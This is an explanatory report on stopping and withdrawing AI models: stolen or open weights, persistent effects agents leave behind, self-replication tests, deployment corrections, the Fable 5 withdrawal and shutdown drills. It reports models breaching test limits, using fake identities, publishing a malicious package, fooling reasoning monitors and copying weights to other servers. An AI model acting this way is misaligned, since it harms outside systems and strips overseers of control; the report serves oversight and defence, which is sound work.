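In at least one encouraging test, OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before publishing them in August 2025, and reported that the results did not reach its threshold for high capability. This is the right test to run, but it shows only what OpenAI's team could get out of the models with the methods of that year. Someone with better methods can try again on the same weights at any time. Tse and colleagues also warn that the usual ways of testing such safeguards can make them look more durable than they are, and that the gap in dangerous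 ability between a model with its safeguards intact and one with them removed grows with the model's size.

More ambitious ideas are still at an early stage. One is to train a model so that its dangerous abilities sit in separate modules, which the developer leaves out of the published version. Researchers have shown this only in small models. All these safeguards have to be in place before the first copy leaves the developer.

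### When an open model is just as able

One objection is that much of this effort is wasted if people can already download a model that does the same things, because a thief then gains little from stealing another and a developer gains little from chasing the copies. Tse and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They recommend judging an open release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, and they expect this risk to be minimal when a model only repeats abilities that are cheap and available elsewhere.

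How far the argument applies depends on the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Their chart, based on an index of 39 benchmarks compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows a lag of roughly one year. These estimates date from 2025, and developers of both closed and open models have released much stronger ones since. CBS News reported in October 2026 that Moonshot acknowledged its most powerful open model, Kimi K3, still trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot also claimed that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The company was assessing its own product, but a model can be behind on average and ahead on one kind of task.

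The objection that open models soon catch up is sound for older models but weak for new ones. If open models lag by twelve months, a thief who copies a model on the day it is finished gets abilities that nobody can download for another year. If the theft happens nine months later, the advantage lasts three months, and after a year it has mostly gone. A developer with limited money for security should spend it on the newest weights first, and can reasonably relax its protection of a model that open ones have overtaken.

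A stolen model has to be compared with open models on the ability that makes it dangerous, because two models with the same overall score can differ in that ability. For example, only one of the developers may have filtered biology out of its training data. The theft still matters if an open model writes software equally well but provides far less information about pathogens.

Applying the argument to every release also creates a problem. Each new open model may add only a little to the risk from the last one, but Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases can add up to a large one. If every release raises the risk by 5% over the one before, ten releases raise it by 63%, even though no single model looked much riskier than those already available.

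A one-year lag is useful mainly if someone uses it to prepare defenses. While only the developer can run a model that finds serious software flaws, it can give defenders access first so they can repair them. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. A leak removes the defenders' head start, and takedowns can't restore it. At that point, warning the maintainers of vulnerable software may do more good than sending websites more takedown notices. For a biological danger, the equivalent would be warning companies that make custom DNA, which can screen orders.

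## What continues after the model is stopped

Even a model that nobody has copied can leave behind things that keep working after it stops. Suppose the accounts clerk asks the payment agent to send suppliers a reminder every morning. The agent writes a short script and schedules it to run on the company's server at eight o'clock. The script runs without the model, so if the developer stops the model on Tuesday, the reminders still go out on Wednesday.

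### What an agent can leave behind

| Left behind | Who can find it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | Whoever administers the machine or service that runs it | The same administrator |
| Published package (software for others to install) | The registry that distributes it, and anyone who knows its name | The registry can block new downloads; each person who installed it has to remove it |
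| Message | The recipient, and the sender if the mail log survives | Nobody; the sender can only send a correction |
| Account on an outside service | The service, and the operator if the agent's log mentions it | The service, or anyone who has the password |
| Changed or deleted record | The record's owner | The owner, from a backup or a history of changes |
| Instruction another service has accepted | That service | The service, until it carries out the instruction |

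A company can clean up its own server and records, but it needs help from outsiders to clean up the rest, and they may not know that an agent was involved.

Accounts are easy to miss because an agent can open them under names nobody at the company would recognise. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub during an AISI test that was stopped on 28 July. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Stopping the evaluation could not close the accounts or withdraw the code.

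An accepted instruction is easier to deal with if it has a future date. A payment scheduled for next Friday will go out even if the agent has been stopped, unless the company cancels it before then. Stopping an agent can also leave a task half finished. If the agent was moving supplier records between two databases, some records will be in the old one and some in the new, and staff will need the log to finish or reverse the move.

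A service that removes what an agent left behind may not know who ran the agent. In May 2026, bot accounts uploaded more than 500 junk packages to RubyGems, the registry for Ruby software, SecurityWeek reported. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* gives a later count of more than 2,000. The maintainers removed the packages and suspended new registrations until 16 May. According to Adlam's *RubyGems May Attack*, three researchers attributed the uploads to OpenAI agents in September, but RubyGems says its own evidence can't establish this. The researchers also found that the campaign had run code on RubyDoc, a documentation service. If they are right about the source, RubyGems went four months without knowing which company to ask what else the agents had left.

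### A package on 15 outside systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it.

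The model had not targeted any of those systems. In a September follow-up, Anthropic wrote that it believed all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One vendor's scanner still leaked credentials, which the model used to access the vendor's live database.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The model publishes the package, and PyPI quarantines it |
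| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing old test transcripts and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies the three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the incidents, with one organisation still not reached |

PyPI acted well before Anthropic knew there was a problem. Anthropic first reported that the package was available for roughly an hour, but Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, checked the registry's public logs and found that PyPI had quarantined it within 18 minutes. During a quarantine, nobody can install the package and its owner can't change it (PyPI, 2024). An administrator can later restore the package or delete it.

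The quarantine prevented new downloads, and the end of the model's session may have prevented a second release, since the model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out. Neither removed the first package from the 15 systems or recovered the leaked credentials. The vendor had to cancel its credentials itself, and could do so only after learning that they had leaked. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion, and the notice came nine days after the package appeared.

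People who install a malicious package may have no contact with the registry or the developer, but a public advisory can help them. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, dates from the same day as the package. It identifies Anthropic's agent as the source, but Hakan reports that as late as 6 September nobody had publicly connected the two. Anyone who found the package on a machine before then could tell that it was malicious, but would not have known whom to ask about what it had taken.

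#### Why only 15

The package reached few systems mainly because hardly anyone was looking for it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack by people on LiteLLM, a package that already had 15 to 20 million installations a week. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. At that average rate, even an 18-minute response would have allowed about 14,000 downloads. (One machine can download a package several times, so the number of affected systems would be lower.)

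In the LiteLLM attack, the first report arrived after 79 minutes, and PyPI took another 72 minutes to act on it. A similar attack on the Telnyx package lasted longer, even though reports from trusted users triggered the quarantine automatically.

To protect themselves, users can set a "cooldown", which PyPI recommends. It makes the installer ignore packages released in the last, say, three days, and would have kept out all three malicious packages. It also blocks urgent security fixes, so users need an exception for them.

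### Agent programs on users' own machines

Some agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, run as programs on a user's computer and call a hosted model over the network. The program runs under the user's login, so it can usually read the user's files and use keys stored on the computer. It may also save notes and records of earlier sessions to disk.

The developer can refuse to serve the model to that user. The program then gets an error, but its files, its notes and the user's keys stay on the machine. The user can enter another supplier's address and key in the program's settings, or connect it to an open-weight model on the same machine. The new model receives the old notes and continues the task with the same permissions. The first developer can no longer monitor the requests, because they don't go through its servers.

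In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex CLI with one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on their own accelerators. They also turned off the step in which a person approves each command. That step protects users who want it, but it gives the developer little control when the program runs on a user's own machine.

A developer can't rely on withdrawing the program either, because a competent programmer with the source code can keep a version running after the developer stops distributing it. In March 2026, a routine update to Claude Code accidentally included its full source code. Other developers mirrored roughly 512,000 lines within hours, according to Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026).

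The saved notes can pass on the old model's mistakes. If a forged email led the payment agent to note a new account number for a supplier, its replacement may treat that number as correct. An unfinished plan could have a similar effect. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions gave it a kind of momentum. A different model might not respond to an inherited history the same way, but starting a fresh session avoids the risk.

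Anyone replacing a model because it misbehaved should also check the saved notes, cancel the keys available to the program that ran it, and look for jobs that start that program automatically. The user or the user's employer has to do this. The developer can supply instructions, or an update that turns off automatic tasks, but a user who has switched to another model has little reason to install the update.

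### Could a system run copies of itself?

A script or package can only do what its code allows, but an agent that copied its weights to another machine and ran them there could keep making new plans after the developer had stopped the original. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying, without human supervision, a complete working copy of itself, including its weights, code and the software needed to run them.

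| What the system needs | Why | Who might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The new copy has to load them | The developer, unless they are already public |
| Compute | The copy needs accelerators | Cloud companies and owners of suitable machines |
| Money or credentials | To rent machines or get into someone else's | Payment companies, cloud companies and issuers of credentials |
| Persistence | The copy must survive restarts and attempts to remove it | The owner of the machine |

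*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can't normally read its own weights, so it can't copy itself the way a program copies a file. To copy its model, an agent needs tools that can access the weights file. An agent using an open-weight model on the same machine may already have that access, or it can download the weights. An agent using a hosted model would first have to steal them from the developer.

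#### AISI's component tests

AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues) divides replication into component abilities and tests them separately in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy on that compute, and keeping it there. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying compute from a cloud company.

On the 11 of the 20 evaluations for which AISI has published a trend, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as getting money and compute, and struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine.

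AISI warns that these controlled tests are simpler than the real tasks, and it judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A real system would also have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each attempt would give someone another chance to notice.

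#### A test of the whole sequence

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test that combined the steps. They instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
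| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 12 (33%) |

Claude and GPT-5.4 could copy only the Qwen weights that the researchers had given them, because their own weights stayed with their developers. They showed a worrying ability to break in and install a model, but they did not replicate themselves.

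The percentages leave out runs where the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times, and counting those as failures cuts its success rate from 19% to about 7%. The higher figure is still the better guide to deliberate misuse, since someone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

In a separate trial, the researchers gave one agent a single prompt on a machine in Canada. Copies of Qwen3.6-27B spread from there to machines in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes, each launching the next. Every copy had its own weights, so switching off the first machine would not have stopped the others.

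The conditions strongly favoured the agents. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences, and the machines in the four-country trial had accelerators large enough to run the model. Most ordinary servers lack such accelerators, which may be the biggest obstacle to this kind of spreading now. Smaller models will weaken that obstacle. Qwen3.6-27B needed only one accelerator and made working copies more often than the 122-billion-parameter model, which needed two.

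These agents were following instructions, so the test doesn't show whether a model would try to replicate unprompted. AISI said there was not yet evidence of spontaneous attempts, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Air and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate, but the researchers had put the models under operational pressure and given them a cluster of machines.

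Anthropic's July incidents provide a little evidence from the real internet. The runs lasted ten hours or more, and Anthropic reports that no model tried to copy itself out. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, although getting money was among the easier steps in AISI's simplified tests. Mythos 5 wasn't trying to replicate, and another model might succeed, but the failure supports AISI's caution about real conditions.

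### Cleaning up after a stop

The work starts before anything goes wrong, since an operator can't easily reconstruct a list of outside effects afterwards.

1. **Log every outside effect.** The program that carries out the agent's requests should record each message, account, upload, scheduled job and changed record, with the time, the service and a way to undo it. The log shouldn't depend on the model's description of its work. Anthropic later tested monitors that read models' reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced them that its surroundings were simulated.
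2. **Prefer reversible actions.** The agent can draft an email for the clerk to send, and archive a record instead of deleting it. The company can hold payments for two hours, longer than the hour OpenAI allows for deciding on a stop.
3. **Attach expiry dates.** If an agent creates 20 scheduled jobs a day and each expires after a week, at most 140 will be active when it stops, and none will be active a week later. A person can renew the few that the company needs. Rented machines and outside accounts should have end dates too, where the service allows it.
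4. **Keep contacts at affected services.** Add to the list of credential issuers whoever can block an account or cancel an instruction at each service the agent uses. TechRadar's article, by an executive at a data company, similarly recommends a map of the outside services behind each application. Agents can also reach services that nobody expected, so developers that test them on cyber tasks should arrange a quick way to report packages to the large registries.
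5. **Preserve the evidence, then undo the effects.** Copy the logs and the agent's files before deleting anything. Deal first with effects that are still spreading, such as a published package, and with instructions that will soon take effect.
6. **Search for remnants before closing the incident.** Compare the log with what is actually on the company's machines and at the outside services. Look for accounts and jobs that the log doesn't mention.

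Reversible actions also help when the alarm turns out to be false. The Hacker News (2025) reported that PyPI quarantined about 140 projects between August 2024 and early 2025 and removed all but one. If it had deleted them all immediately, it would have lost the history of the one that survived. But drafts and holds take up people's time. A company that sends thousands of routine messages a day can't have a clerk approve each one, so it should reserve these steps for actions that would be hard to correct.

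The final search can be much larger than the first. Anthropic initially reviewed about 141,000 test runs. While preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it found that the review had missed a set of runs with internet access, including a fourth intrusion from January 2026. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) that contained signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

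A company with one payment agent can do its search in a day or two. It should list the scheduled jobs on every machine the agent could reach, check recent changes to supplier records, and ask the bank for all pending instructions. A monthly job may show no sign until its next run, so someone should check again after that date before closing the incident.

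## Withdrawing a model from users

Refusing every request to a hosted model is technically simple, but it can hurt people who depend on it. If a company loses its payment agent on a Friday evening, its suppliers may go unpaid on Monday. A developer that can choose only between full service and none will be tempted to wait until it is certain the model is dangerous, so it also needs milder steps it can take on weaker evidence.

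### Five classes of deployment correction

A deployment correction is any restriction or withdrawal that a developer applies to a model already in use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts these into five classes, and the table shows how each applies to the payment agent.

| Class | What the developer can do | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular users, or serve only an approved list | Refuse the one company whose account a fraudster has taken over |
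| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | Allow 20 requests an hour |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can consider at once, stop customers retraining it, reduce its autonomy | Block any output that changes a supplier's account number |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, restrict tools, offer a narrower model | Let the agent read invoices but not pay them |
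| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Refuse every request |

A developer can combine these. It might let outside auditors retrain the model, for example, while denying this to everyone else.

The choice also depends on what the developer knows. It has to identify users to block them and recognise an output to filter it. A cap on requests requires neither, so the developer can impose one within minutes of an alarm, before anyone understands the cause. Caps work especially well on agents, which need many requests to complete a task. An agent that normally makes a request every ten seconds would need 18 hours to do an hour's work under a cap of 20 requests an hour. A cap does little if a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

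O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A company raises its hourly request cap after a long period of safe use. Agents that used to hit the cap within minutes become practical, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the cap for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services. In another invented case, the company removes its model from everyone because attackers have a leaked model that could break into approved customers' accounts, so an approved list offers no protection.

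The framework covers only models whose developer, or another company upstream of the users, still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models, for which they call the restrictions "largely unenforceable". When a partner company holds a copy of the weights, they want the developer's contract to require the partner to carry out any correction.

### Preparing for a withdrawal

Most of the work comes before an incident. The paper's preparation stage has five parts.

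1. **Model the threats.** Trace each possible catastrophe back to specific weaknesses, such as an insider or a flaw in the login system, and update the list regularly.
2. **Agree on fallbacks.** Work out with customers what they will use if the model disappears, starting with those whose failure could injure someone. The fallback may be an earlier model, ordinary software or a person.
3. **Set triggers.** One example is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous model.
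4. **Write the response plan.** Say who does what and who may decide, then train the staff on the likeliest and the worst events.
5. **Bring in partners.** Cloud companies and others with access to the model need the same tools and procedures.

Authority to act is the easiest part to get wrong. In a third hypothetical case, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at 1 a.m. to get more computing power. An automatic limit restricts the service to essential users, and the security team needs until 5 a.m. to work out what is happening. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader checks the plan and orders a full shutdown without asking anyone.

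O'Brien and colleagues compare this with Toyota's production lines, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. They favour automatic corrections where people would be too slow, and human judgement where the plan has gaps. OpenAI seems to be moving towards more automation. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that the company told members of Congress on 2 September 2026 that it was building towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment.

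O'Brien and colleagues borrowed most of their methods from cybersecurity, and in 2023 they had few real withdrawals to learn from. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to build on it. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to pull a model once many products depended on it.

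### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is a much larger test. Both share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was intended for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
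| Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives an order to bar all foreign nationals |
| 12 June | Anthropic announces that it is removing both models from everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Access returns, with the cloud platforms to follow as quickly as possible |

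#### The reason and the objection

The government cited national security authorities. Its letter didn't specify the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A legal briefing in National Law Review (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the order, but the detailed account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which objected to them.

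Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass. It also wanted such orders to follow a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic's best evidence came later, from tests it ran itself. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little danger, but Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion.

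#### How long it took

Neither of Anthropic's posts gives the time of the last successful request, so outsiders can't calculate the stop latency. The announcement has the same date as the order. If that date is in Eastern time, the company decided what to do within 6 hours and 39 minutes of the order. A small developer news site confirmed the shutdown, reporting that calls to Fable 5 were already returning errors (devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, written in the same week). The shutdown therefore probably took hours, and certainly no more than a few days.

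That estimate may not hold on every platform, because customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The National Law Review briefing advised companies to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the suspended models. Anthropic's logs would show when each platform stopped doing so.

#### What customers lost, and what they could use instead

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of its first 22 days. Customers had used it for only three days before the order, so few could have rebuilt their business around it. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer suddenly withdrew a model that companies had used for a year.

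Some customers may have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it, because their software automatically adopts the newest model. The briefing advised companies to search for the model's name in internal tools, test systems and fallback rules, and to look for aliases, which are general names that point to the current version.

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which was a good fallback for ordinary work. But customers that had chosen Fable 5 for its greater ability lost that ability. The errors suggest that Anthropic did not switch every call automatically and that some customers had to change their own settings. A company in a regulated industry might have needed a new review before switching, because its approval covered only Fable 5.

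#### How the models came back

If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality in real time, it could have kept serving Americans on 12 June, although checking so many people would have drawbacks, including a loss of privacy. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped with the repair.

The models returned with corrections milder than withdrawal. Mythos 5 became available again to an approved list of users on 26 June. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so the correction still inconveniences customers.

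Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, the company agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it finds, to search for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models.

### What makes a fallback work

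A lot can go wrong when a customer changes models, even when the retirement is planned and customers have plenty of warning. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists what customers had to check.

- Calls to the old names return an error, with no automatic switch to a new model.
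- A version that a customer has retrained for its own work stops on the same day as the original.
- Moving from GPT-5 mini to its recommended replacement quadruples the price of input and raises the price of output from $2 to $5 per million tokens.
- The replacements reject some settings that the old models accepted, so a program that changes only the model's name may fail.

Google planned to start automatically sending requests for two Gemini models to newer models on 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Customers' programs keep running after such a switch, but the answers, speed and price change.

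For the payment agent, returning an error is safer than silently switching to another model. The clerk notices at once that nothing is being paid, whereas an untested model might misread invoices for days before anyone notices. A customer running a service that answers frightened callers at night may prefer a weaker model to none. The developer can let each customer choose in advance, since there will be no time to ask during an emergency.

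A fallback's usefulness also depends on who supplies it. Opus 4.8 helped Fable 5's customers because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. It would not have helped a customer whose account Anthropic had closed. A second supplier covers that case, but the customer has to maintain another contract and test its prompts on another model. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines is the hardest for anyone to take away and also the hardest to correct, because only the customer controls that copy.

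Executives at security companies give similar advice in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. They recommend listing which processes depend on which models, planning a fallback for the most important, and not relying on one supplier. Smaller companies will find this harder, and one executive thinks they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

When a developer withdraws a model, its users may all need the substitute at once. Suppose the withdrawn model handled 30% of the developer's requests and the substitute handled 20%, with capacity for 25%. Demand for the substitute would rise to 50%, so half the requests sent to it would fail. The developer can load the substitute onto the accelerators that the withdrawn model has left idle, but it should find out in advance how long that takes. It also needs a rule for which users to serve first until the extra capacity is ready.

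### Why developers hesitate

Withdrawing a model costs the developer money immediately. Customers stop paying, ask for refunds or move to a competitor, and may sue if the contract doesn't clearly allow the interruption. A contract that guarantees 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, while Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. O'Brien and colleagues recommend including an exception for emergencies in such contracts, so that nobody feels pressure to restore a dangerous model to meet an availability target.

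The harm from leaving a dangerous model running falls mostly on people other than its developer. Suppose an alarm has a 2% chance of being real, and a real one would cause $1 billion of harm, so the expected loss is $20 million. Shutting down for a day costs the developer $10 million and its customers $5 million, so a shutdown is worthwhile overall because the total cost is $15 million. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any harm, it would be spending $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million, so it will probably keep the model running.

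A milder correction can change that decision. If a cap on requests costs the developer $1 million and prevents 80% of the harm, saving the developer an expected $1.6 million, the developer would impose the cap out of self-interest. The remaining 20% of the risk may still be unacceptable.

Customers' attachment to a model adds to the pressure to keep it available. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). One complained that no newer model came close for cybersecurity research. A few comments don't show how many people would leave, but these were about a routine replacement, with a newer model already available. An emergency withdrawal gives customers less notice and perhaps a worse substitute.

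Critical services are the hardest case because stopping the model may lead to deaths. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent cases, a sudden shutdown will disrupt its work to prevent a harm that might not have happened. Letting such customers keep access through an approved list helps only if the model is still safe for them to use. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the model's role in some areas from the start instead of relying on a fallback.

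A company may hesitate to withdraw a model because it could lose customers to a less careful rival, or because it expects an open model to offer the same ability soon anyway. O'Brien and colleagues mention a mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use, that would cover part of a member's losses from having to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules to stop careless companies from passing their costs to careful ones. It would also have to pay for false alarms, or members would still wait until they were certain a withdrawal was necessary.

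Withdrawing a model doesn't always do lasting damage. Anthropic still sells the Fable line, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the latest version as available through the same three cloud companies. But the government had ordered the Fable withdrawal, so customers had less reason to blame Anthropic than if it had acted on its own initiative.

### Cursor, and where customers go

OpenAI plans to stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor on 12 November 2026. It gave 76 days' notice and said it would not provide any future models during that period. OpenAI distrusted SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, partly because Elon Musk had admitted in court that his company xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

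Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes three ways to carry on.

| Option | What the user would lose |
|---|---|
| Connect a personal OpenAI key | Autocomplete, background agents and several other features; usage costs extra |
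| Install OpenAI's own coding extension in Cursor | Cursor's AI features for that work |
| Switch to another model in Cursor | OpenAI's models |

OpenAI recommended the extension because its dispute was with Cursor's new owner, not with individual programmers. To withdraw a dangerous ability, OpenAI would also have had to restrict the personal keys and the extension, or the same people could have kept using that ability.

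A competitor, Anthropic, was ready to step in. Its co-founder Tom Brown said it would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget. A customer can also replace a hosted model by building on open weights, which the developer cannot recall. Cursor had built its own model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, but it later told US congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

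OpenAI briefly extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off on 12 November, and the two companies then reached a new agreement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build*. OpenAI's models, including Astra, will stay on SpaceX's coding platform, which the article calls Grok Build, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The article's details may be unreliable, because it dates the verdict in Musk's lawsuit to the week before, while Engadget had reported that the verdict came in May.

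The dispute therefore shows what Cursor's users could have done, but not how many would have switched or how well their work would have gone. It also shows that a threat to withdraw a model can win better terms from a customer. Such a threat works in a commercial dispute, where the developer can wait 76 days.

If a developer withdraws a model for safety reasons and customers switch to a rival's model with the same flaw, the danger remains. The developer should warn other developers as soon as it finds the flaw, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest secure channels for this. A rival then has to decide, while new customers are arriving, whether to correct its own model.

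### A shutdown drill

Few organisations appear to test their ability to stop an AI system. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The survey covered organisations that use agents. Developers may do better, but a developer's shutdown also depends on its customers being ready.

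A developer can rehearse most of a withdrawal without interrupting anyone's work.

1. **Deploy a stand-in.** Put a small, harmless model with its own name at every endpoint that serves the real one. An endpoint is an address where programs can call a model, and the list should include every cloud platform and region.
2. **Create test customers.** Give them ordinary accounts and tokens, and have their programs call the stand-in every few seconds.
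3. **Raise the alarm.** Send the on-call staff a realistic report at an hour they don't expect, with the most senior people unavailable. Record when it arrives and who makes the decision.
4. **Withdraw in stages.** Impose a cap, then an approved list, then a full shutdown. Record the last successful answer at each endpoint.
5. **Keep calling.** Continue for at least two hours, to catch tokens that still work and endpoints that come back.
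6. **Test the fallback on real work.** Ask volunteer customers to switch for half a day, and check their results as well as whether their programs ran.
7. **Restore the service.** Make somebody approve the return. Fix whatever failed, and repeat that part of the drill within a few weeks.

A test on a stand-in model can't reproduce the load on a popular model or the fear of losing revenue. The developer can test the load separately by moving a growing share of real traffic to the substitute model. It can test the decision by giving executives a case with uncertain evidence and a realistic financial cost, then measuring how long they take to decide.

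### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor needs the drill logs because the claim that a developer "can shut down any model" is too vague to check. The table gives invented results for a drill with 60 endpoints and 400 test tokens.

| Evidence | Example result | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Measured stop latency | Two minutes at the typical endpoint; over two hours in total | Whether the clock ran from the decision to the last answer anywhere |
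| Share of endpoints reached | 57 of 60 (95%) | Who compiled the list, and whether it includes cloud regions and old versions |
| Tokens still working after an hour | 12 of 400 (3%) | What they can reach and when they expire |
| Success of fallback | 8 of 10 customers switched; 94% of invoices correct, against 98% normally | Whether people checked the work, and what happened to the other two customers |
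| Who had authority | The night security lead, who decided 11 minutes after the alarm | Whether the authority is in writing and covers a full shutdown |
| Date of the last test | Five weeks ago | What has changed since then |

Three endpoints were still responding when this drill ended after two hours, so the model had not stopped, and a developer who summarised the drill as "a two-minute shutdown" would be wrong. If all three belonged to one cloud company, a phone number and a contract clause might fix the problem. If nobody knew they existed, the assessor should doubt the whole list.

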